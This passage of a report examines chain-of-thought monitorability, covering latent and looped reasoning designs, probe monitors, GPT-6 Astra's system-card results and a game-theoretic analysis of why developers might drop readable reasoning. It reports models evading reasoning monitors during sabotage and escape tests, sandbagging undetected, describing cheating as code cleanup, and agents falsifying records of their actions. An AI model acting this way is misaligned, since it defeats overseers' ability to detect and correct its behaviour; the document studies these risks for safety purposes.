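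Opaque depth can also grow while a model keeps writing. Wang and colleagues correctly say that their design does not lengthen the total chain of computation, because an ordinary model also runs all its layers once for every token. But their design lets the chain return to the first layer without passing through a token, which an ordinary model can't do, so opaque depth grows with the length of the text. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a design whose hidden path runs through the prompt as well as the response, but says that gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

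### What has held these designs back

Developers have had good technical reasons to stay with text. An ordinary model can process all the tokens in a training document in parallel, as it does with a prompt. If each input also depends on the internal state from the previous position, the model must work through the document in order. Coconut needs one more pass than it has latent steps, and it must run the passes one after another. This is tolerable for six steps but not for a document of thousands of tokens.

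Wang and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this. They run an ordinary pass over the whole text, then a second pass in which each position receives the state the first pass computed for the previous position. Each pass handles all positions in parallel. In one experiment, 75% of training batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. That averages 1.28 passes, or 28% more computation, and the benefit was similar to that of 50% more training text.

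Instability is another obstacle, because repeating the same computation can magnify small faults. Geiping and colleagues' first large training run failed when the model began to produce the same internal state for every token. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the loop, so it did equally well with one round or 32. The third succeeded after they changed how the model rescales its internal numbers and made it learn in smaller steps. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that a competing looped model was so unstable that its researchers tried 12 training configurations for each number of loops.

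Newer methods are more reliable. *Closing the Loop* trained its model on 310 billion tokens, compared with 7.7 trillion for Ouro, an earlier looped model. Training also stayed stable in a longer run of 1.48 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues' models went wrong beyond the number of passes used in training until the researchers made 3% of training batches use three passes. The models then stayed stable for 1,000 passes, though the researchers do not know exactly why three are enough. Developers can also convert an ordinary model instead of starting from scratch, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4. *UpLoop* (2026) tests a conversion method that needs no more total training computation than an ordinary model, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

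Looped models are also harder to serve to customers. A simple version stores a separate set of numbers for each token on every loop, so three loops triple that part of the memory. In GLM-5.4, the second loop reuses most of what the first stored and adds only a short window of its own, apparently 128 tokens long. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, cut this memory to a third in a 1.6-billion-parameter model without lowering its average score. Wang and colleagues' fed-back state adds less than 1% to the computation per token and works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. These changes remove much of the overhead, but a looped model still has to run its extra layers.

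Debugging has improved least. When an ordinary model fails, its developer can read its reasoning to find where it went wrong, or to discover that training had rewarded cheating, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Developers cannot get such an explanation from a latent model's internal states. They also still need written reasoning to train latent models. When Coconut was trained without gradually replacing written steps, it did no better on maths than a model that did not reason at all.

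### Can a monitor read internal states?

Developers can still monitor a model that reasons without readable text by inspecting the numbers it reasons with. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests how well this works. It compares models that wrote out their reasoning, models that reasoned in latent steps and models that answered immediately, all built on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. The latent models used CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant with a decoder that turns each latent step back into text.

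The researchers ran intervention tests like OpenAI's on maths problems and everyday knowledge questions, adding hints such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. They used correct hints because a wrong answer that matched a wrong hint would have revealed the hint's influence. At first, some of the latent models did not rely on the hints. CODI did worse on maths when given the correct answer, scoring 31% compared with 56% without it. The researchers therefore trained all the models to exploit hints, after which every type got more than 90% of the hinted questions right.

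They tried several kinds of monitor. One was a language model that read the written reasoning. Others were language models trained on labelled examples, which read either the visible text or a translation of the latent steps. The last was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal numbers as the model answered and was trained to recognise reliance on the hint.

The probe was the most consistent across tasks and types of model. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on maths, where the working often led to a different number from the answer. They had more trouble with the knowledge questions, because a model can justify the same answer in several plausible ways. Translating the latent steps into text and training a monitor on that text eliminated the difference on maths but not on the knowledge questions. On a different set of questions, the monitors kept most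 of their accuracy on maths and lost some on knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words.

This result shows that researchers can monitor latent reasoning, but it covers only one simple behaviour in very small models. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and could label examples of it. Written reasoning can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, such as the Hugging Face agents' belief that a scorer would read their transcripts, which nobody would have trained a probe to detect. A probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

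Translating latent steps into words could in principle answer more open-ended questions. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first latent step often corresponded to an intermediate result in the calculation. But Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learned from written solutions, so their latent steps may stay unusually close to human reasoning. A model that developed its own internal methods through large-scale reinforcement learning could be much harder to translate.

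Some systems learn to describe a model's internal states in ordinary language, but these descriptions can also be fluent and misleading. Sheffield and colleagues do not count them as readable if training has strongly pushed them to carry as much information about those states as possible, because the words may then work as a code. A developer would need to check the descriptions against something it could measure independently, as OpenAI did with cheating on programming tasks. Such checks are hardest for the long hidden plans that matter most.

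## How GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had put recurrent depth into Astra, a model it was about to release. According to the article, the technique improved Astra's performance, but Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. Two days later OpenAI released Astra and confirmed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. How much recurrent depth contributed to this is still disputed.

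Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim recounts. Kahn (2026) collected other reactions in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it much further.

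Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra resembles the looped model in the worked example above and still has to write out long reasoning. Some critics were relieved. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Pachocki did not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, so outsiders can't tell how much depth Astra gained over Sol. Kahn reports that Pachocki also expected monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

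Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. The request covered architectures without a monitorable chain of thought. Monitors can still use Astra's chain of thought, so OpenAI did not clearly ignore the request. But the short section on data and training in Astra's system card does not mention recurrent depth.

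### What the monitors could see

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the tests and scoring method the company developed in 2025, with some additions. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models, and OpenAI varied what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at long lengths |
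| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths of output |

The last row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's own monitoring system reads both.

OpenAI found that most of the gap in the reasoning-only scores came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more chains that were empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, including one built on impossible coding tasks. But comparing chains of equal length understates the loss for most users, because they choose an effort setting, not a length. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

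The gap remained on two tests even when Astra reasoned at length. One covers destructive actions, and the other involves health questions and a patient's opinion. The researchers' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked unrelated to the change. The models with heavily shortened reasoning that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested had done much the same on medical questions.

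Astra's wording also became more ambiguous. On the impossible coding tasks, it often described cheating workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model finds acceptable-sounding reasons for what it is going to do anyway, but not proof of deliberate concealment. Such wording makes cheating harder for a monitor to detect whether or not the model intends to deceive it.

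The better results from monitoring actions and outputs are only partly reassuring. The improvement was real on the patient-opinion test and one other, because Astra's final answers more often disclosed what had influenced them. On a test of secret side tasks, Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to the monitor's mistakes in judging Sol.

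### Thinking without writing, and writing to order

Two abilities help to explain these scores. No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning. A model with more of this capability can do more before a monitor has anything to read. CoT controllability is how well a model can shape the form or content of its chain of thought when instructed to. A model with this ability could in principle leave out anything it had reason to omit. Neither ability is a form of misbehaviour or a direct measure of monitorability.

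OpenAI measures controllability with CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. In one task, models had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything other than the question. Two earlier models still discussed the question and the odd instruction in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the right answer.

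The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, ran its own tests of both abilities. OpenAI published the results in the system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon on maths problems (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

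OpenAI compares only chains of similar length because long chains are harder to control, and a model that wrote less would otherwise appear more controllable. Astra's increase held across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. The absolute level depends heavily on the test, since the two organisations scored Sol at 16% and 48%, but both found a large rise.

The time horizon in the last row is based on competition problems and a success rate of 50%. AISI warned that contamination might have made the figure for Astra too high. If the problems or their solutions were in the training data, the model could have recalled answers without working them out. AISI also had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

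In December AISI reported a slightly larger gap. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Astra's level at problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only when models were explicitly told to do it, and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

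AISI could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning. It was more compressed than that of the two earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though some of them would probably have made sense with more context. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning became less legible later in long tasks. A more practical problem for AISI was that, in long simulated cyber operations, up to 80% of the summaries that OpenAI provides to outsiders in place of the raw text were missing. An outside monitor that depends on these summaries would have had little to read, however legible the raw reasoning was.

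### When the model tries to avoid detection

The tests described so far did not encourage Astra to hide anything. OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, and in most of them it told the model to misbehave and avoid detection. The results depended on what the monitor could see and on whether the misbehaviour left a trace in the model's actions.

| Behaviour tested | Monitor that saw only the reasoning | Monitor that saw everything |
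|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of simulated OpenAI services | Astra evaded it far more often than Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
| Escape from a restricted environment | Astra could evade it, especially at low effort | No evasions |
| Attack on a decoy, with the model aware of the monitor | Missed some attacks, after catching all of them when the model was unaware | Caught every attack |
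| Deliberate failure on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's | Caught almost none for either model |
| Deliberate failure on coding tasks | Caught none of Astra's cases | Caught 2.1% of Astra's cases |

The results for sabotage, escape and attack are fairly reassuring as long as someone monitors Astra's actions. In the sabotage test, however, OpenAI's production monitoring system did worse than the specialised monitor, and Astra had some success at avoiding the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

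Deliberate failure, which researchers call sandbagging, is a different problem because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have got it right. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how much protection a model needs, so this weakness could affect those decisions too. When instructed to, Astra could also lower its score on one of the monitorability tests, though it could not raise it. In the last two rows of the table, the monitor with access to everything was the first layer of the production system.

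OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and the monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time. The company infers that Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that this is too narrow, because a model could write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan and leave only the incriminating step unwritten. The maths test does not rule this out, because any maths at all was suspicious in that setting.

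These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI has evidence that it misbehaves less than Sol unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour that monitors missed, though probably not all of it, since Astra's actions were generally easier for monitors to judge.

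OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. According to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. The second finding makes any monitoring score harder to trust, because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

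### Intelligence, training or architecture

OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 position paper's first author and an OpenAI researcher at the time, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

OpenAI's chief scientist gives a broader explanation in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay the company published three days after the release. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that better pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, has made models much more capable without written reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Pachocki also blames the way developers now use models, which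 mixes the models' reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the line between text it trains on and text it tries to leave alone is blurring, and this would happen even if models stopped getting smarter.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, provides experimental evidence for such indirect pressure. It finds that when training penalises bad outputs without assessing the reasoning, the reasoning can still come to look safe while the behaviour stays bad. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. Both effects are compatible with OpenAI's statement that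 it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

Developers can also apply direct pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought in some training runs for earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, although it found no clear drop in monitorability. Google tested the effect in a small training run, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). When the training process had access to the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that access, the share stayed about the same.

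Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of Astra's decline in monitorability but argues that the drop is too big to fit the trend. He estimates that a model of Astra's general ability should have a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but Astra's is 31. He also points to an unexpected change in how well models can control their chains of thought. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that models struggled to do this, and that larger models did somewhat better but further training after pretraining made them worse. With Astra, OpenAI found that this control improved during reinforcement learning. A smooth increase in intelligence does not obviously explain why the same kind of training began to have the opposite effect.

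OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months after Astra's release, separates some of these causes. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when they had better pretraining, measured by how well they predicted unseen text (perplexity), and after some changes in architecture. Later in training, reinforcement learning and data written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

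The study partly supports OpenAI's explanation. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models better at almost everything, so they can't easily avoid the increase in no-CoT capability that comes with it. But architecture also matters, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data are distinct from intelligence. Developers choose how much of each to use, what to train for and what data to include.

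draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, agrees that better perplexity reliably raises no-CoT capability and adds that architectural improvements, such as looping, can raise it further. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, gives figures for the gap. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look normal for its perplexity. A line fitted only to earlier models puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another.

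These enormous deviations support Mowshowitz's view that something besides better pretraining changed, but they don't show what. Looping could produce such a gap, and so could contaminated test problems or more maths in the training data. A trend line fitted to weaker models may also be a poor guide to much stronger ones.

Intelligence alone probably doesn't determine how well a model can control its chain of thought. Cheng found that Google's Gemini models do this better than OpenAI's models, even when the Gemini models are weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still scored higher than all the models available in October 2026. Gemini's lead is more likely due to differences in training than to a hidden advantage in intelligence.

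*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also found that the correlation between capability and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of maths, programming, science and instruction-following tasks. Capability rose in most runs, while most of the gains in monitorability came early. With maths alone, the average monitorability score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on all four kinds of task raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09 over the same periods.

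The choice of training data could also restore some of the lost monitorability. When the researchers first trained the 4-billion-parameter model without instruction-following tasks, its monitorability peaked at 0.54. Adding a second stage with only those tasks raised the peak to 0.64, and raised the smaller model's peak from 0.42 to 0.57. It is uncertain whether this would help a model like Astra. A model that follows instructions better may also be better at following instructions about its own reasoning, so the same data could raise controllability as well as monitorability in ordinary use.

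Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a more direct repair by rewarding models for reasoning that carried information about the answer that followed, without using a monitor or labelled examples. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or training on synthetic documents. The result is good evidence that developers can improve monitorability after it has declined, but repairing damage that researchers deliberately caused in a test model is easier than repairing an unexplained loss in a leading model.

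### How much was efficiency

OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra and trained the model to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Both choices could count as giving up monitorability for efficiency.

We can roughly estimate how much recurrent depth contributed to the rise in no-CoT capability. Looping multiplied the no-CoT time horizon of Thinking Machines Lab's research model by about 2.3. If it had the same effect on Astra, Mowshowitz's 5 to 9 minutes would become 12 to 21, still short of the 31 minutes that AISI measured. The whole rise from Sol's 3.6 minutes is a factor of 8.6, or a little over three doublings, and looping would account for just over one of them. Astra is far larger than the model Thinking Machines tested, and OpenAI has not said how many loops it uses, so the true contribution could be quite different. But the estimate suggests that architecture was not the main cause, as OpenAI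 says, though it contributed enough that OpenAI's critics are right not to dismiss it.

Recurrent depth is also not a clear example of an efficiency measure. Kahn describes it as a way to use less computing power per prompt, at a time when businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. The published looped models, however, do more computation per token. OpenAI may have found savings that those models lack, but The Information described a gain in performance.

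Shorter reasoning matters more for ordinary monitoring because it accounts for most of the gap in OpenAI's standard tests. Its cause is harder to identify. A model may write less because it is more capable and needs fewer written steps, or because training for brevity made it leave out steps it might otherwise have written. The experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that moderate pressure to be brief does little damage by itself, at least in small models. They did not test a model that can also do half an hour's worth of maths without writing anything, where brevity training might remove the only sentence a monitor could have used.

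Of the factors that made Astra harder to monitor, controllability (its ability to shape its own reasoning) is probably the least related to efficiency. The November study connects it with reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which developers use mainly to make models more capable. Controllability did little to hinder monitoring in OpenAI's ordinary tests, where Astra wasn't told to shape its reasoning, but it probably explains much of why monitoring was weak in the adversarial tests.

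Capability is therefore probably the largest cause of Astra's decline in monitorability, followed by pressure for brevity and then recurrent depth. The evidence does not support a more exact division. Capability and efficiency are also hard to separate, because a model that can solve a problem without writing saves its developer money. So Astra could write out less of its reasoning without OpenAI deciding to give up readability. OpenAI could narrow down the causes by training smaller versions of Astra that differ only in whether they use recurrent depth and whether training rewards them for saving tokens, and giving each the same monitorability tests.

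## Why a developer would keep or drop readable reasoning

OpenAI did not intend to make Astra's reasoning less informative, but a developer still decides how much to spend on slowing or reversing such a decline. It has selfish reasons to spend something, but it also has an incentive to spend too little, because some of the benefits of readable reasoning go to other firms and the public.

### What a developer gains by keeping it

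Developers use readable reasoning to find out what training has taught a model. A reward shows whether the model passed its tests but not why, and no theory reliably predicts how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking what a model has learned. If training rewards only results and never judges the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki says this is the main reason OpenAI has hidden the chain of thought from users since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A lesser reason was to prevent distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the text.

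Monitoring can also catch faults before customers do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, lists more chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's responses to the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. The monitors read actions as well as reasoning, so the 20% is not due to readable reasoning alone. But OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will accept a large computing overhead for monitoring after a public failure.

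When monitoring fails, readable reasoning helps investigators. Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Some of the agents had already falsified records of their own actions. Greenblatt argued that if they had been able to plan at length without writing, they could have constructed an elaborate false account that neither their reasoning nor their earlier actions would have exposed.

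The last benefit is evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case for reasoning models. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities that written reasoning adds. Astra's progress at working without a chain of thought makes the first part harder to establish, and its control over what it writes makes the second harder.

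OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November OpenAI called monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases. If the company applies these standards to itself, a model it can't monitor could delay its research. Other firms may lose less by giving up readable reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring.

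### What a developer gains by dropping it

Shorter or latent reasoning can save time and money, and some latent designs also make a model more capable for its size. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fortune* that reasoning with fewer readable steps is harder for rivals to distil. Preventing distillation is a weak reason to drop readable reasoning, because a company can get much of the same protection by hiding the text from customers.

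Fear of being overtaken may matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other developers might go further with opaque designs even if OpenAI did not. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's broader argument that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

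A developer can also see falling behind as a danger to the public. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other AI. He warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. But a company that believes its own models are the safest can use the argument to justify almost any shortcut that keeps it ahead.

### A game with five firms

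A simple game shows how these incentives can lead firms to a result none of them wants. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose five firms build models with readable reasoning. A firm that drops it gains 12 from lower costs and better performance, but loses 6 because it is worse at debugging its models, investigating incidents and making its safety case. Its decision also makes every firm lose 4, itself included. This shared loss could come from an accident that scares customers away from the whole industry, or from losing evidence that all the firms had used to learn about misbehaviour.

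If only one firm drops readable reasoning, it ends up with 12 − 6 − 4 = 2, and the other four firms lose 4 each.

| Firms that have dropped it | Result for each firm that dropped it | Result for each firm that kept it | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −14 |
| 2 | −2 | −8 | −28 |
| 3 | −6 | −12 | −42 |
| 4 | −10 | −16 | −56 |
| 5 | −14 | – | −70 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 2 if it drops readable reasoning. For example, if two firms have already dropped it, a third gets −8 by keeping it and −6 by dropping it. So all five drop it and lose 14 each, although all would be better off if none did. Each firm that drops it causes a total loss of 20 across the five firms but bears only 4 of that itself.

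**A larger private loss can solve the problem.** If the private loss from dropping readable reasoning is 9 instead of 6, a firm that drops it alone ends up with −1, so no firm has a reason to start. A firm gains by dropping it alone only if its private loss is below 8. A developer whose safety case depends on readable reasoning might therefore keep it without any agreement with its rivals. If firms differ, with a private loss of 3 for one and 9 for the rest, the first firm drops it and gains 5. The others lose 4 each but keep it, because they would lose 5 if they followed.

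**Competition can remove the gain from dropping readable reasoning and still leave each firm with a reason to drop it.** Suppose the gain of 12 comes from being ahead of rivals. A firm that drops readable reasoning alone still gains 12, but each of the other four loses 3 in sales. Once all five have dropped it, nobody is ahead and the savings go to customers through lower prices. Each firm then loses 6 + 20 = 26, which is worse than the 14 in the original game. But the last firm to keep readable reasoning would lose 12 in sales and 16 in shared losses, or 28 in total, so it still does better by dropping it too.

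**Secrecy weakens restraint.** Suppose the firms face this choice repeatedly, and each will keep readable reasoning as long as it believes the others are doing so. In the original game, a firm that openly drops it gains 2 at first, then loses 14 in every later round because the others follow. That gives the firm a good reason to keep it, but a firm that can hide the change may keep gaining 2 each round. As a single gamble between gaining 2 and losing 14, dropping it secretly has a positive expected value when the chance of discovery is below one in eight.

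Secrecy can also start a race to drop readable reasoning by mistake, because a firm that wrongly believes a rival has already dropped it loses its reason to hold back. When news of Astra's recurrent depth leaked, Pachocki said he was replying to prevent a race set off by "confused reporting". Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that a race based on the false belief that OpenAI was using neuralese would be "incredibly stupid". Carroll was right, but competitors had little besides OpenAI's word that the belief was false.

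The game leaves out everyone except the five firms. Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's failure in July, and the public would suffer much of the harm from a worse one. The game also has only two options, keeping readable reasoning or dropping it entirely. In practice, a developer can shorten the reasoning a little or add one more loop, and each step may look harmless compared with the last. This is why some researchers, according to Hashim, want a norm that developers never sacrifice any monitorability for performance.

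### How far voluntary restraint has held

The clearest voluntary rule is that developers should not train a model based on the content of its reasoning. OpenAI recommended in March 2025 that developers avoid "strong optimization pressure" on leading models' chains of thought, as *The Most Forbidden Technique* recounts. In practice, developers should not show the reasoning to the models that grade attempts during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally shown it to some of their graders.

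Anthropic's breach was larger. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

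The main error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were faulty, a sample of that size would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem. It would probably have missed the smaller error, since the chance of finding a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes is about 1%. Another check is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

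OpenAI's breach affected fewer episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) says that a grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after it built an automated system to detect such errors and ran it on past training. The company argued that the breach did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

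Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But it described damage that the tests could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million training attempts, too few to show up in the average score. They might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, because they would contain about 150 million tokens if the whole run contained ten trillion, which is Redwood Research's rough guess. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%.

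None of this looks like a firm deliberately giving up readable reasoning to gain an advantage. Anthropic did not spend a few weeks of staff time protecting something its safety argument barely relied on, which is what we would expect from a firm that stood to lose little itself. The breaches also show how little outsiders can see. In a post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed its own breach. Both companies deserve credit for reporting errors that nobody else could have found, but a rule that depends on firms reporting themselves is a weak basis for trust between competitors.

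Following the rule perfectly would not be enough to keep reasoning informative. Astra became harder to monitor without any significant breach of the rule, as far as OpenAI can tell. Redwood Research warns against focusing on this rule alone, partly because new models learn from text written by older models and may pick up their habits.

OpenAI's broadest promise, made in its system card for Astra, is that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. The card does not say what the limit is or which score it applies to. The score matters because Astra became harder to monitor through its reasoning but easier to monitor through its actions. The card also says monitoring could rely on a model's internal numbers or on self-reports that OpenAI calls confessions. OpenAI could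 therefore give up readable reasoning completely without breaking the promise.

OpenAI's December proposal for shared safety checks starts with monitorability but leaves the threshold open. There is a reasonable argument for not setting one yet, because nobody knows how much monitorability is enough and the situation is changing quickly. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A threshold based on the models of that spring might have blocked Astra six months later. But a threshold is useful only if it can block a model that a company wants to release. Until OpenAI states one, neither its rivals nor the public can tell whether it has kept its word.

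OpenAI has shown restraint in other ways. By Pachocki's account, it limited Astra's recurrent depth, and it published detailed results that made its new model look worse. These actions are better evidence of its intentions than the promise is, but they do not show what it would do if a competitor gained a large advantage from deeper latent reasoning.

### Whether it is worth defending

Some researchers doubt that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. During the argument over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop for safety. He thought past efforts to protect it had been worthwhile, but he opposed making it a principle and said that strategies that depend on it will eventually fail. He also considered it bad strategy to coordinate the whole field around it.

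Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the fact that a tool will eventually fail is no reason to break it early, when it is still useful and nothing can replace it. Shavit also rejected the claim that the technique is unsound, arguing that researchers have developed ways to measure how far they can rely on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but feared a gradual slide towards many more loops. Greenblatt acknowledged that chains of thought have limitations, but thought it very valuable that models still need them and write them in something close to ordinary language.

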